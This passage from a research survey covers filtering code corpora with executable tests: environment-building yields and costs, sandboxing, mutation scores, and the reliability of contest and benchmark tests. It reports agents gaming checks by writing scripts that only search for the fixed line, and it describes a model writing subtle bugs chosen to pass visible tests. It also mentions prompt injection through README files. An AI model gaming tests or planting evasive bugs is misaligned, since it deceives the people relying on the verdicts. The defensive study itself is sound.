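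| Candidate pull requests | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| A model accepts the task description | 437 (31%) | 585 (45%) |
| The repository builds and most tests pass | 402 (92%) | 422 (72%) |
| The rebuild command and test parser work | 383 (95%) | 342 (81%) |
| Some test fails before the fix and passes after it | 136 (36%) | 171 (50%) |

A corpus filter doesn't need the check on task descriptions, which removed the most candidates. The relevant figure is the share of attempted repositories that ended with a result for each test, which was 88% for C# and 58% for Rust. Across all languages except Python, it was 71% (2,600 of 3,642). Python is excluded because an older version of the system skipped the parsing stage for it.

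The last row matters for using commits as a source of test oracles. Even when everything ran, at least half of these pull requests had no test that distinguished the old code from the new. Li and colleagues think most of those pull requests never contained one, because their system recovered such tests in 92% of the cases where people had confirmed they existed.

The causes of failure also differ by language. Commands that ran out of time or memory caused 61% of the failed C and C++ builds, and Li and colleagues expect that higher limits would fix most of these. In JavaScript and TypeScript, the most common problem was that the agent could not work out how to run the tests. Between 10% and 21% of failed builds, depending on the language, came from snapshots whose source code could not build without changes. Since most failures have other causes, a failed build is weak evidence that the code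 is wrong.

Wang and colleagues had a much lower yield. They started with 137,048 pull requests and got 28,513 (20.8%) to run with readable test results. The share was about 40% for Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, 27% for Java, 19% for Rust and roughly 10% for C, C++ and C#. After they checked that results were repeatable and that the tests matched the task, 11,133 remained.

C# is among the worst languages in SWE-Bench++ and the best in RepoLaunch, so these rates can't depend only on how hard each language is. SWE-Bench++ has a model fill in a fixed template and allows five attempts at a build, while RepoLaunch lets an agent try commands freely for up to 60 steps. They also used different models and repositories, and defined success differently. Anyone planning a filter should run a pilot on a few hundred repositories from their own corpus before relying on a published rate.

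The largest effort is *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), carried out at Alibaba. The team collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025, dropped those that were very large or had no tests, and favoured those linked to a reported issue, which left about a million candidates. Their agent built working environments for 717,122 of these, a success rate of 75.9%. Another 90,571 environments came from pull requests without a linked issue. The combined set covers 52,960 repositories, with an average of about 15 environments each.

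For every pull request, the agent had to write a script that fails on the old code and succeeds on the fixed code. A script can meet this condition without running the code if it searches the source text for a line that the fix adds. Such a script would accept any program that contained the line, even if the rest was wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore had a model read each script while the agent was still working and reject those that only searched the text, which forced the agent to try again.

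This shortcut is common enough to matter. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that told the old and new code apart 85.0% of the time, but the rate fell to 77.8% after the checker removed scripts that only searched text. About one in twelve of its apparent successes was therefore worthless as a test, compared with about one in nine for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may do this less often, but the check is easy enough that corpus builders have little reason to skip it.

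### What share of a corpus can run

All three projects chose repositories that were likely to have working tests, so none of these rates is the share of all public code that runs. Li and colleagues took repositories with more than 1,000 stars, which are bookmarks from other users. Wang and colleagues required over 100 stars, at least 10,000 lines of code and a recognisable test framework. The environments Chen and colleagues built from issue-linked pull requests amount to 2% of the pull requests they collected, and the team never tried to run the vast majority of the others.

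An older benchmark, *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025), excluded most of its repositories before measuring a success rate. It began with 2,590 active Python repositories and kept the 391 that used a single standard configuration file and had no container files of their own. A fixed script then set up 62 of the 391, which is 15.9% of the repositories tried but only 2.4% of the original set. The share of the full 2,590 that could have run is unknown.

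Popular repositories are much more likely to have tests. Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, searched for test files in several groups of 335 GitHub repositories. They found test files in 94.6% of the most-starred repositories, but in only 57.0% of a random group with mostly small star counts. The rate was 52.8% among projects whose creators said they had "vibe-coded" them, meaning that an AI tool wrote the code with little human review. The search relied on file names and locations, so it would have missed tests written inside ordinary source files, as is common in Rust.

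Private code may have even fewer tests. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes 4,687 repositories that companies contributed for research and training. Reviewers had already rejected code below a professional standard, yet 73.7% of the accepted repositories had no automated tests. Another 16.3% had basic tests, and 10.0% had tests that Savenkov calls comprehensive, meaning at least ten test files or three test directories. These counts also come from examining files, so some of the tests may not work.

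The closest thing to a figure for unselected repositories comes from research on energy use. For *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines*, Saavedra, Mendes and Ferreira (2025) drew random GitHub ID numbers and found 626,637 public, unarchived repositories. Only 20,001 of them (3.2%) had used GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically, in 2024. This isn't the share that can run, because many working projects don't use the service and some use it for other jobs. But in the random group that Hora and colleagues examined, where every repository had at least five stars, 52.5% had configuration files for this or a similar service. The two measures differ, but the gap is so wide that even a five-star minimum probably excludes most repositories on GitHub.

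The share of a corpus's repositories that would give a usable verdict is roughly the share with tests multiplied by the share of those that an agent can get running. With the 57% from the random group and the 71% from RepoLaunch, this is about 40%. Replacing the 71% with the 20.8% from SWE-Bench++ lowers it to 12%. For private code like Savenkov's, the two estimates are 19% and 5%. The higher figures are probably too optimistic, because they apply a success rate from popular repositories to obscure ones. But popular repositories tend to be larger, so the share of files that belong to a working repository may be higher than the share of repositories that work. Even in those repositories, passing tests give no evidence about files that the tests never run.

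An agent can write tests for a repository that has none, but these tests can easily be too weak. When Huang and colleagues gave their agent Python repositories without tests, the agent succeeded if it ran an entry point or a few simple checks that the program starts. It scored 92.0% on these repositories, compared with 50.5% on repositories that came with both tests and container files. The first score was higher because the agent only had to get the program to start, and a program that starts without crashing can easily be wrong.

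### A budget for one million repositories

Suppose a quick search of file names has found a million repositories with tests. The search would have to cover about 1.8 million repositories like those in the random group, or 3.8 million like Savenkov's, to find that many. Suppose also that an agent tries once to get the latest version of each of the million running, and succeeds 70% of the time.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
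|---|---|---|
| Model use | $1.70 per attempt, the RepoLaunch average | $1,700,000 |
| Compute | 2 hours per attempt on a four-core machine, at an assumed $0.20 per hour | $400,000 |
| Storage | 700,000 environments of an assumed 2 GB each, for 3 months at an assumed $0.02 per GB per month | $84,000 |
| Total | | about $2.2 million |

This comes to about $3.10 for each repository that works. The total leaves out staff, network traffic and the cost of running mutants, which repeats many of the tests many times. The next section covers running mutants.

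Model use is the largest cost and the least certain. The $1.70 is an average over several languages, from $1.23 for Java to $2.68 for C and C++, using a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. In most languages, working out the rebuild command and the test parser cost more than the build. Graph2Env used about 1.4 million tokens per repository with a much cheaper model, priced at $0.22 per million input tokens. If nearly all the tokens are input, as they were in RepoLaunch, a million repositories would cost about $310,000. But Graph2Env handles only Python, and its tests passed less often than a filter would need. In Li and colleagues' comparison of several systems for Python, model costs range from $0.10 per attempt, with 20% to 30% of builds succeeding, to $19.10, with about half succeeding.

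A corpus builder can save money by trying a fixed script first and calling a model only when the script fails. Li and colleagues decided against such rules because about a third of the repositories that look simple are not, and it is hard to tell which in advance. This matters less for a corpus builder, who can run the tests to see whether the script worked. On their benchmark of 152 builds, one rule-based tool succeeded in 32% of cases. Using it first might avoid up to a third of the model calls, but it would cut costs by less than a third because easy repositories are also the cheapest for an agent.

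The compute estimate allows two hours per repository, one to create an environment and one to repeat the builds and tests. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of just under an hour per task across ten languages, and Wang and colleagues report 67 minutes. Python alone can be faster, and Huang and colleagues report 24 minutes. Finishing a million repositories in 30 days would take about 2,800 machines running continuously.

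Large projects could raise the compute cost considerably. Li and colleagues used six machines with a total of 336 cores for 30 days, and their results for languages other than Python cover 3,642 launches. If the machines spent all that time on these launches, each launch took 66 core-hours, compared with 8 in the budget, and a million would cost $3.3 million at the same price. The true figure must be lower because the machines also ran other experiments, but the budget's compute figure could still be several times too small.

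Storing the environments is cheap if they share files. Chen and colleagues stored the common base layers only once, and the assumed 2 GB covers only the files unique to each repository. One could also delete the environments and keep only the build instructions, but a later rebuild may fail if a library has changed or is no longer available.

The budget covers one version of each repository. Checking many past commits would cost more, but the cost would grow more slowly than the number of commits. Guo and colleagues start from an environment that works for a nearby version of the same repository and change only what the new version needs. Their system took 43% less time than the strongest competing system they tested and produced more working environments.

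### Running code that nobody has checked

A corpus that may contain planted bugs may also contain malware, and building a repository can run its code before any test starts. For example, many package managers run scripts during installation. The environment therefore has to be isolated from the first command.

An ordinary container offers only partial protection because it shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on. Chen and colleagues gave every build its own virtual machine, which is harder to escape. Huang and colleagues used containers but recommend further precautions for running such a system at scale. The containers should run without administrator rights and with limits on memory, processor time and the system functions they can call. They should connect only to approved network addresses and install packages from a controlled copy of the public registries,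 because attackers publish malicious packages under names that resemble popular ones.

Network access is the hardest of these to restrict because installation and some tests need it. A reasonable compromise is to allow downloads from the controlled registry during installation, then disconnect the container before running the tests. Tests that call outside services will fail, but many of them would fail anyway without a password or access key.

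The agent is another weak point because it reads documentation written by strangers and can run commands. A malicious README file could contain instructions meant for it. Keeping all passwords and keys out of the container limits the harm the agent could do by following them.

Code under test can also fake its own results, because it runs in the same container as the test framework. It could print a line that looks like a passed test or end the run early with a success status. Comparing the tests that ran with the framework's earlier list of tests would catch an early exit. Wang and colleagues use a deliberately broken assertion to check a parser. Such an assertion would also expose a suite that always reports success, but it could miss code that fakes the result of one particular test.

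## Using mutants to grade the tests

Once every test in a repository has a result, a corpus builder still has to decide how much a pass shows about the code. The mutation score is a fair guide to how well the suite would catch ordinary bugs, as long as the tests check for the right answers, but it is unreliable for bugs that someone chose because the tests miss them.

### From mutants to a score

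The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the tests several times on the unmodified code. Set aside any that fail or give changing results, and keep the failing ones for review, since one of them may have exposed wrong code.
2. Generate mutants on the lines that the remaining tests run. The score applies only to these lines and should come with the coverage figure.
3. Drop mutants that do not compile, and drop duplicates.
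4. Draw a random sample from what is left.
5. Run the tests on each sampled mutant and stop at the first failure. An endless loop also counts as a kill, because the tests would never finish.
6. Look for equivalent mutants among the survivors and remove them.
7. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number that remain.

Many mutants never produce a test result. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), Kiele, Saad and colleagues ran mutmut, a common Python tool, on the solutions to the 164 HumanEval tasks. Of the 2,841 mutants it generated, 37% failed to run or timed out.

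Suppose 100 mutants compile, the tests kill 70 of them, and 12 of the 30 survivors are equivalent. The uncorrected score is 70%, and excluding the equivalent mutants gives a corrected score of 70 out of 88, or 79.5%.

Running a sample of the mutants gives nearly the same score as running all of them. If a suite has a score *p* and the sample contains *n* mutants, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 400 mutants and a score of 80%, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points, so the true score probably lies between 76% and 84%. The size of the program hardly affects this error. The sample has to come from the whole list of mutants. Picking a few lines and running every mutant on them gives a larger error because, as Petrović and colleagues found at Google, tests mostly kill either all the mutants on a line or none of them.

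### What the mutants cost to run

The running time is roughly the number of mutants multiplied by the time the test suite takes. A project with 5,700 mutants and a two-minute suite needs 190 machine-hours. The table applies this estimate to the 700,000 working repositories in the earlier budget, assuming that every repository is like this one and that a machine-hour again costs $0.20.

| Mutants run per repository | Machine-hours per repository | Cost for 700,000 repositories |
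|---|---|---|
| All 5,700 | 190 | $26.6 million |
| 400 | 13.3 | $1.9 million |
| 20 | 0.67 | $93,000 |

Building the environments cost about $2.2 million. Running every mutant would cost twelve times that, while running 20 would add about 4%.

Twenty mutants are too few to distinguish a score of 75% from one of 85%, because the standard error is 9 points. But they are enough to find useless suites. A suite with a true score of 80% has less than a 0.1% chance of killing fewer than 10 of the 20, and one with a true score of 20% has about a 0.3% chance of killing 10 or more. A sensible plan is to run 20 mutants on every suite and 400 only on those whose first result is close to the cut-off.

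Coverage data saves more time. If the tool records which tests run each line, it can run only those tests on a mutant of that line. If those tests take 12 seconds on average, instead of two minutes for the full suite, a sample of 400 mutants takes 80 minutes instead of about 13 hours.

Google, which runs about 500 million tests a day to check 60,000 code changes, doesn't attempt full mutation runs. The system that Petrović and colleagues describe mutates only changed lines that tests already cover, makes one mutant per line, and skips code such as logging statements. Restricting the mutants to changed lines would suit a corpus of commits. Making one mutant per line also loses little when the tests catch either all of a line's possible mutants or none, but a corpus builder should pick that mutant at random. Google's system doesn't compute a score, and it favours the kinds of mutants that survived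 in similar code and that developers found useful, so a score based on its selection would probably be too low.

Spreading the mutants across the program can also help. In *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016) chose places to mutate so that every statement was as close as possible to a mutated one, measured along the paths the program can take. Simple random selection needed about twice as many mutants as their method to produce a set coupled to 70% of the real faults in their data. Their method suits a search for gaps in a test suite, but a random sample is safer for estimating a score because the error formula applies to it.

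### Removing equivalent mutants

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. That range makes an uncorrected score hard to interpret. If the tests kill 60 of 100 mutants, the score after excluding equivalent mutants is 62.5% if 4 are equivalent and 98% if 39 are.

One old method compiles the original and the mutant and compares the machine code. If the machine code is identical, the two are equivalent, but equivalent programs can also compile to different machine code. Shu and colleagues compared this method with classifiers trained on labelled mutants and with simply asking a language model. They used 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants, half for training and half for testing. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the equivalent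 and non-equivalent mutants.

| Method | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing compiled code (best variant) | 50.8% | 10.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 72.2% | 69.0% |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| CodeT5+, fine-tuned | 85.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4, asked without examples | 53.6% | 19.4% |

The compiler scores are low partly because Shu and colleagues counted every pair that failed to compile as a wrong answer. If the code in a corpus already compiles, comparing machine code is a reasonable first check. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, so its result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

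UniXcoder is a small code model with 110 million parameters. Its published averages for Java imply that it found 160 of 249 equivalent mutants (64%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 1,401 others. In the example with 12 equivalent mutants among 30 survivors, a classifier with this accuracy would remove about 8 of the 12 and raise the score from 70% to 76%, compared with a true score of 79.5%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the training and test mutants came from the same 19 programs.

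The C results are harder to apply because 83% of the C test mutants were equivalent, far more than in an ordinary sample. By the same arithmetic, the best classifier found 438 of 453 equivalent mutants but wrongly flagged 11 of the other 91. Wrongly removing a survivor makes a weak suite look stronger, which is the worse mistake for a filter. If a person can only inspect a few survivors per repository, it makes more sense to report a range, from the score with no survivors removed to the score with all the flagged ones removed.

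### Do mutants stand in for real bugs?

A score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch bugs. Allamanis and colleagues cite a 2014 study by René Just and colleagues in which 27% of real faults were not coupled to any mutant. René Just is also an author of the two later coupling studies described below, so the three studies are not fully independent.

Petrović and colleagues examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google developers had recently fixed. For each bug, they had the faulty code, the fixed code, and the tests that came with the fix. They generated almost 400,000 mutants on the lines that the fixes touched and ran the tests on both versions. A mutant counted as coupled to the bug if it survived on the faulty version and only the tests that exposed the bug killed it. About 70% of the bugs had at least one coupled mutant. Existing tests already covered the faulty changes,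 so a coverage report would have given no warning.

They then inspected 50 of the 459 bugs without a coupled mutant.

| Why no mutant was coupled | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has a suitable operator, but it is too weak | 14 | The deletion operator leaves `return` and `break` statements alone |
| A suitable operator exists, but the tool leaves it out | 13 | The code uses the wrong variable or function name |
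| No obvious operator exists | 23 | A configuration setting is wrong, or the specification itself is |

If the 50 are typical, about 14% of all the bugs were of the last kind. Petrović and colleagues say that mutation testing can help check whether someone implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right algorithm. Wrong code in a corpus will often use the wrong algorithm, since it includes programs that do something sensible but not what the task asked for.

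Better operators can recover some of the rest. Allamanis and colleagues added two that draw on the project's own code. One replaces a name with another of the right type, and the other replaces a fixed value with one used elsewhere in the project. Combined with the standard operators, these raised the coupled share of 253 real faults to 80%, but they produced about four times as many mutants. The second operator seems especially worthwhile for training data because Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that wrong numbers are among the bugs models copy most readily from a corpus. Standard tools replace a number with −1, 0 or 1, which often crashes the program immediately and so hardly tests the suite.

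Coupling in this sense doesn't guarantee that a test written to kill the mutant will expose the bug. In Google's suites, only tests that exposed the bug killed a coupled mutant, but someone shown the surviving mutant might have written a different test that killed it and still missed the bug. A suite can also score high without killing the few mutants coupled to a particular bug.

As a rough calculation, suppose a suite has a mutation score of 80% and catches coupled bugs as often as it kills mutants. It would then catch 80% of the coupled 70%, which is 56% of all bugs, plus some unknown part of the other 30%. It would therefore miss between 14% and 44% of ordinary bugs.

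### Mutants written by language models

A language model can make changes that no fixed rule would produce. Tip and colleagues describe a JavaScript package that failed whenever a folder name contained a dot. The developers fixed it by calling `path.join` instead of `path.resolve`. The model suggested several such swaps on that line. In a closer study of four other real bugs, it produced either the original bug or a mutant that failed the same tests.

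*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SMART, a system that tries to make such mutants more like real bugs. It splits a method into pieces, finds six similar cases in a collection of 130,000 past bug fixes, and shows them to a model fine-tuned on mutants coupled to real bugs. On 1,991 Java bugs, 90% of its mutants compiled and 96% were not duplicates.

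SMART has a "real bug detection rate" of 92.6%, against 57.9% for LLMut, an earlier method that shows the model a fixed set of examples. This rate is the share of bug-revealing tests that kill at least one mutant, not the share of bugs found. It also rises with the number of mutants, and SMART usually produced far more. The fairest comparison uses the one model that produced similar numbers of mutants under both methods, Qwen2.5-32B on Defects4J. There SMART still did better, with 92.9% against 77.8%, but the gap was less than half as large.

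The quality of the individual mutants changed less. On Defects4J, roughly 40% were coupled to the bug under either method, even with a looser definition of coupling than Google's. Wang and colleagues count any mutant that a bug-revealing test kills. They also measured how much the tests that fail on a mutant overlap with those that fail on the real bug, where 100% means the same tests. The average overlap was 38% for SMART, up from 26%. SMART's mutants are more realistic, but most still behave quite differently from the bug they are meant to resemble.

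Another approach keeps only the mutants that are hard for tests to kill. In *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent made 2,636 mutants from correct solutions to 800 repair tasks in real repositories. Every mutant had to fail at least one of the developers' own tests for the bug, which rules out equivalent mutants. Sun and colleagues then had a model write ten test suites per task, ranked the mutants by how many suites they survived, and kept the top half of those that had survived more than three.

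Model-written tests detected an average of 39.8% of these mutants, compared with 71.0% of mutants made by conventional methods. The rate is lower partly because Sun and colleagues had discarded the mutants that such tests kill easily. A corpus builder can use the detection rate on these harder mutants to compare two suites that both kill nearly every simple mutant, but not to estimate how many naturally occurring bugs the tests would miss.

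### Accepting, strengthening or discarding a suite

There is no standard cut-off score for a good enough test suite. The cut-off should depend on the miss rate that is acceptable for the filter. Given the range of 14% to 44%, a score of 80% seems adequate for general noise but not for much else.

Some test suites never run the code they are supposed to check. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) includes a machine-learning project whose tests killed none of 255 mutants in its training script because no test imported the file. A corpus builder should discard such a suite but not necessarily the code, which is unchecked and can still be examined with methods that don't run it.

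Suites in between are worth strengthening. Otterson tested a loop for this on four Python modules. One model writes a first set of tests, mutmut lists the surviving mutants, and a second model sees each one and writes tests to kill it. The loop ends after four rounds, or after two in a row that kill nothing new. Otterson ran it five times per module, and froze the first set of tests each time so that different second models started from the same point.

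When Claude Sonnet 5 was used for both roles, the added tests killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%. Module averages ranged from 50% to 99%. The added rounds cost about 56 cents per module. When GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the added tests, the rounds cost about 10 cents per module and the tests killed more mutants.

A model's repeated failure to kill a mutant is weak evidence that the mutant is equivalent. On one module, the first tests always left ten surviving mutants. Claude killed exactly five of them in all five runs, but GPT-5.6 Terra killed all ten in four of its five runs.

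Some of the difference between the models came from the software used to run them. In an earlier experiment, a limit on reply length silently cut off Claude's longer answers, and the program recorded these as rounds without kills. This gave the other model a very large but false advantage. Anyone running such a loop on a corpus should check for truncated replies, or a technical failure will look like a test suite that can't be improved.

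Like most test generators, the loop also deletes any new test that fails on the unmodified module, but in a corpus, some of those tests may fail because the module has a bug. The first experiment deleted only 19 tests for this reason, so a corpus builder could easily save such tests and check them against the task description.

Mutants can also grade formal specifications, which state in logic what a correct output must satisfy. A specification can be too weak, just as tests can. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) took 1,006 contest problems with verified solutions and collected wrong outputs, most of them by running mutants of the solutions. It then checked whether each specification rejected them, which exposed 60 incomplete specifications. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, and its specification accepted the answer [−9, −8]. Comparing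 outputs also avoids most of the trouble with equivalent mutants, because a mutant that behaves like the original produces no wrong outputs.

### Mutating suspect code to find the fault

So far the original program has served as the reference. Mutation-based fault localisation instead starts with a program known to be wrong. If changing one line makes a failing test pass, the fault is probably on or near that line.

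A method called MUSE, as Wang and colleagues describe it, gives each mutant *m* the score

*S*(*m*) = *a* − (*F*/*P*) × *b*

where *a* is the number of failing tests that the mutant makes pass, and *b* is the number of passing tests that it makes fail. *F* and *P* are the numbers of tests that change in each of these directions under any mutant. The ratio keeps the second term from swamping the first, since breaking a program is much easier than fixing it. A line's score is the average over its mutants.

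Suppose a program has ten tests and two of them fail. A change on line 40 makes both pass and breaks nothing, while a change on line 12 fixes nothing and breaks five tests. If these are the only mutants, *F* is 2 and *P* is 5. Line 40 then scores 2 and line 12 scores 0 − (2/5) × 5 = −2, so line 40 is the place to look.

If all ten tests pass although the program is wrong, there is no failing test for a mutant to fix, so *a* and *F* are zero and every line scores zero. The method needs at least one failing test, and that test has to be right. For example, it can't flag the comparison in `age > 18` until a test expects True at 18. If a correct program fails because of a bad assertion, the same calculation will flag a correct line, and changing that line to pass the test would break the program.

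Mutation results from an earlier version of a program can also help locate faults. *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2023) describes SIMFL, which records which tests kill each mutant while the program still works. When tests fail later, it looks for methods whose mutants had made the same tests fail. SIMFL ranked the faulty method first for 113 of 224 real Java faults, and kept 80% of its accuracy when it used only 10% of the mutants. It suits a corpus of commits, where the runs that grade the tests would already have produced most of the data, but it still needs failing tests to start from.

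A mutant that passes every test may be a repair, but usually it isn't. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (Kim, Park and Yoo, 2023) cites PraPR, a repair tool built on the operators of a mutation tool. For 106 of 395 real Java bugs, PraPR found a change that passed all the tests, but the change was correct for only 17 of those bugs. So even with a trustworthy failing test, about five in six of the apparent repairs were wrong, and a corpus builder who accepted them automatically would replace known bugs with hidden ones.

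An edit alone gives little evidence of whether it fixes a bug or introduces one. One fix in a Java charting library changed `!=` to `==` in a check for missing data, which is just the kind of change a mutation tool would make to break the program. Only the surrounding code, or an independent idea of what the method is for, shows that the fixed version is correct. When the code passes every test, a surviving mutant can still be worth showing to a reviewer because it marks a line where the tests accept two different behaviours. The reviewer then has to use the task description to decide which one is correct.

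### Faults chosen because they survive

The estimate of a 14% to 44% miss rate treated coupled bugs as random draws from the mutants. That is a reasonable approximation for accidental bugs, but an attacker can check what the tests miss before choosing a bug. A suite that kills 99% of 5,700 mutants still misses 57, and anyone who can run the tests can find out which ones. Some will be equivalent, but the attacker needs only one that isn't. Those tests will miss a bug chosen this way 100% of the time, whatever their mutation score.

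Kiele and colleagues measured how easily a model can do this. They used the HumanEval and MBPP tasks, each of which has a few basic tests and a much larger extended set. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the task, the correct solution and the basic tests, and had one attempt to write a subtle bug that would pass them. The researchers used the extended tests, which the model never saw, to confirm that the result was a bug. The table shows the share of all generated mutants that passed the basic tests and failed the extended ones.

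| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (mutmut) | 4% | 6% |
| Model that could not see the basic tests | 12% | 23% |
| Model that could see them | 88% | 79% |

These basic tests are respectable by the usual measure. They killed 83% of the mutmut mutants that ran on HumanEval and 79% on MBPP, and the true scores are higher because some surviving mutants must be equivalent to the original code. But the same tests accepted most of the bugs that the model wrote to get past them. When Kiele and colleagues allowed the model up to three attempts, with feedback after each failure, it succeeded on 98% of the HumanEval tasks.

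Tests that the attacker hasn't seen are a much better defence. A typical bug that passed the basic tests failed between 10% and 30% of the extended ones, so even a modest number of new tests would probably have exposed it. A corpus builder can write new tests after collecting the code and keep them private. The expected answers have to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. This rules out most raw repositories, because whoever planted the bug may also have written the tests and documentation.

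Private tests still miss some bugs. Kiele and colleagues inspected the 65 Gemini 3.1 Pro mutants that passed both the basic and the extended tests. Nine were equivalent, seven exploited an ambiguity in the task, and 49 were real bugs. Those 49 are about one in ten of the clear bugs that passed the basic tests, though the mutants were not written to evade the extended ones.

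## How often a test-based filter errs

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite catches faults that a tool or a model inserted. Measuring how often a test-based filter misjudges programs that people write requires many programs reliably labeled as correct or incorrect. Programming contests supply millions, because a contest site runs every submission on its own hidden tests and records a verdict. Researchers can run a different set of tests on the same submissions and count how often the results disagree with the verdicts.

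Contest studies treat correct code as the positive class. Their "true positive rate" is the share of correct programs that pass, and their "true negative rate" is the share of wrong programs that fail. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the first, and the miss rate is 100% minus the second.

### Four sets of contest tests

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, compared four public datasets in this way, using about 11 million contest submissions.

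| Dataset | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 18.5% | 14.8% |
| CodeContests+, about 25 tests per problem | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| CodeContests+, about 97 tests per problem | 10.7% | 16.2% |
| HardTests | 10.8% | 31.9% |
| CodeContests-O, before feedback | 10.6% | 14.0% |
| CodeContests-O, final version | 9.1% | 10.6% |

Many of the tests in CodeContests come from altering existing inputs. For the other three datasets, language models wrote programs that generate inputs, and solutions known to be correct supplied the expected outputs. Cai and colleagues extended this method by running the tests on known correct and wrong solutions, showing the model which solutions the tests had misjudged, and letting it revise the tests up to three times.

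They seem to have measured the final rates on the same solutions that supplied the feedback, so the tests would probably do somewhat worse on new programs. The rates before feedback are a safer estimate for a corpus without labelled solutions.

Errors are also spread unevenly across problems, which an average does not show. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,166 problems with 1.72 million labelled submissions. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the original CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of the correct programs. A filter using those tests would lose nearly all the correct solutions to these problems, rather than a few solutions to every problem.

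This result is hard to reconcile with the 14.8% in the table, because even if the tests accepted every correct program on all the other problems, the average false-alarm rate per problem would be at least 35%. Cai and colleagues would have lowered the rate by first removing supposedly correct programs that failed the public example tests, and they may have lowered it further by comparing outputs more flexibly.

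Wang and colleagues found two main reasons for the mass rejections. First, many inputs broke the rules of the problem. For example, a task might be to order jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on. If two jobs in the input depend on each other, no valid order exists, and a correct program may crash or print nonsense. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests were valid. Second, many problems have several right answers, and the dataset had no checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. Jobs can often go in many valid orders, but a plain text comparison accepts only the order the reference solution printed.

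A corpus builder who has solutions labelled correct or wrong can screen out unreliable test suites before filtering. Wang and colleagues selected the problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. Their check took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores, but a smaller sample of submissions for each problem would be enough to find the worst suites.

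### Why the HardTests figures disagree

Two other studies found a much lower false-alarm rate for HardTests than Cai and colleagues did. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025), who made HardTests, used ten human submissions to each of 800 problems. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 problems, half of which needed a special checker.

| Measured by | Programs | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
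|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Contest submissions | 10.8% | 31.9% |
| Shi and colleagues | C++, ordinary problems | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | C++, problems needing a special checker | 24.6% | 13.4% |
| He and colleagues | Python | not given | 7.0% |

Shi and colleagues removed several reasons for correct code to fail. They deleted the invalid inputs, which made up 2.7% of the HardTests tests, and judged outputs with checkers they had improved. They also copied the compilers and settings of the contest site Codeforces, so a program had the same memory limits and ran at a similar speed as when it first passed. Cai and colleagues ran everything in a general-purpose sandbox. A filter rejects a program if it fails even one test, so a few invalid inputs or a slightly slow machine can make it reject many correct programs.

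The miss rates differ in the opposite direction, which the same causes would also explain, because a setup that fails more programs of every kind will catch more wrong code by accident. Shi and colleagues saw a slight effect of this kind when they deleted invalid inputs from CodeContests+ and the miss rate rose by 0.1 points. Neither group changed the conditions one at a time for HardTests, so how much each contributed to the gap is unknown. But the average false-alarm rate in the CodeHacker figures is 7.6%, close to the 7.0% that He and colleagues found, so 31.9% looks like the outlier.

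The labels may also contain a few errors. Shi and colleagues argue that some programs officially marked "accepted" have hidden bugs. If so, rejecting those programs is not a false alarm.

### Tests from real repositories

Ordinary software has no official judge, so the best evidence comes from benchmarks in which a model tries to fix a real problem in a repository and its fix is run against the tests the developers wrote for their own. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks, which experts screened for unfair tests.

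OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in the tests or the task description, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

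The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because models tend to fail tasks with unfair tests. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. That share is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the rest, and it already exceeds the earlier estimate of 5% to 10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. It is a share of tasks rather than of correct solutions, some of which pass a faulty test by luck or because the model remembers the original fix.

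OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic check flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers on each, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, which could be low because only flagged tasks received the closer review.

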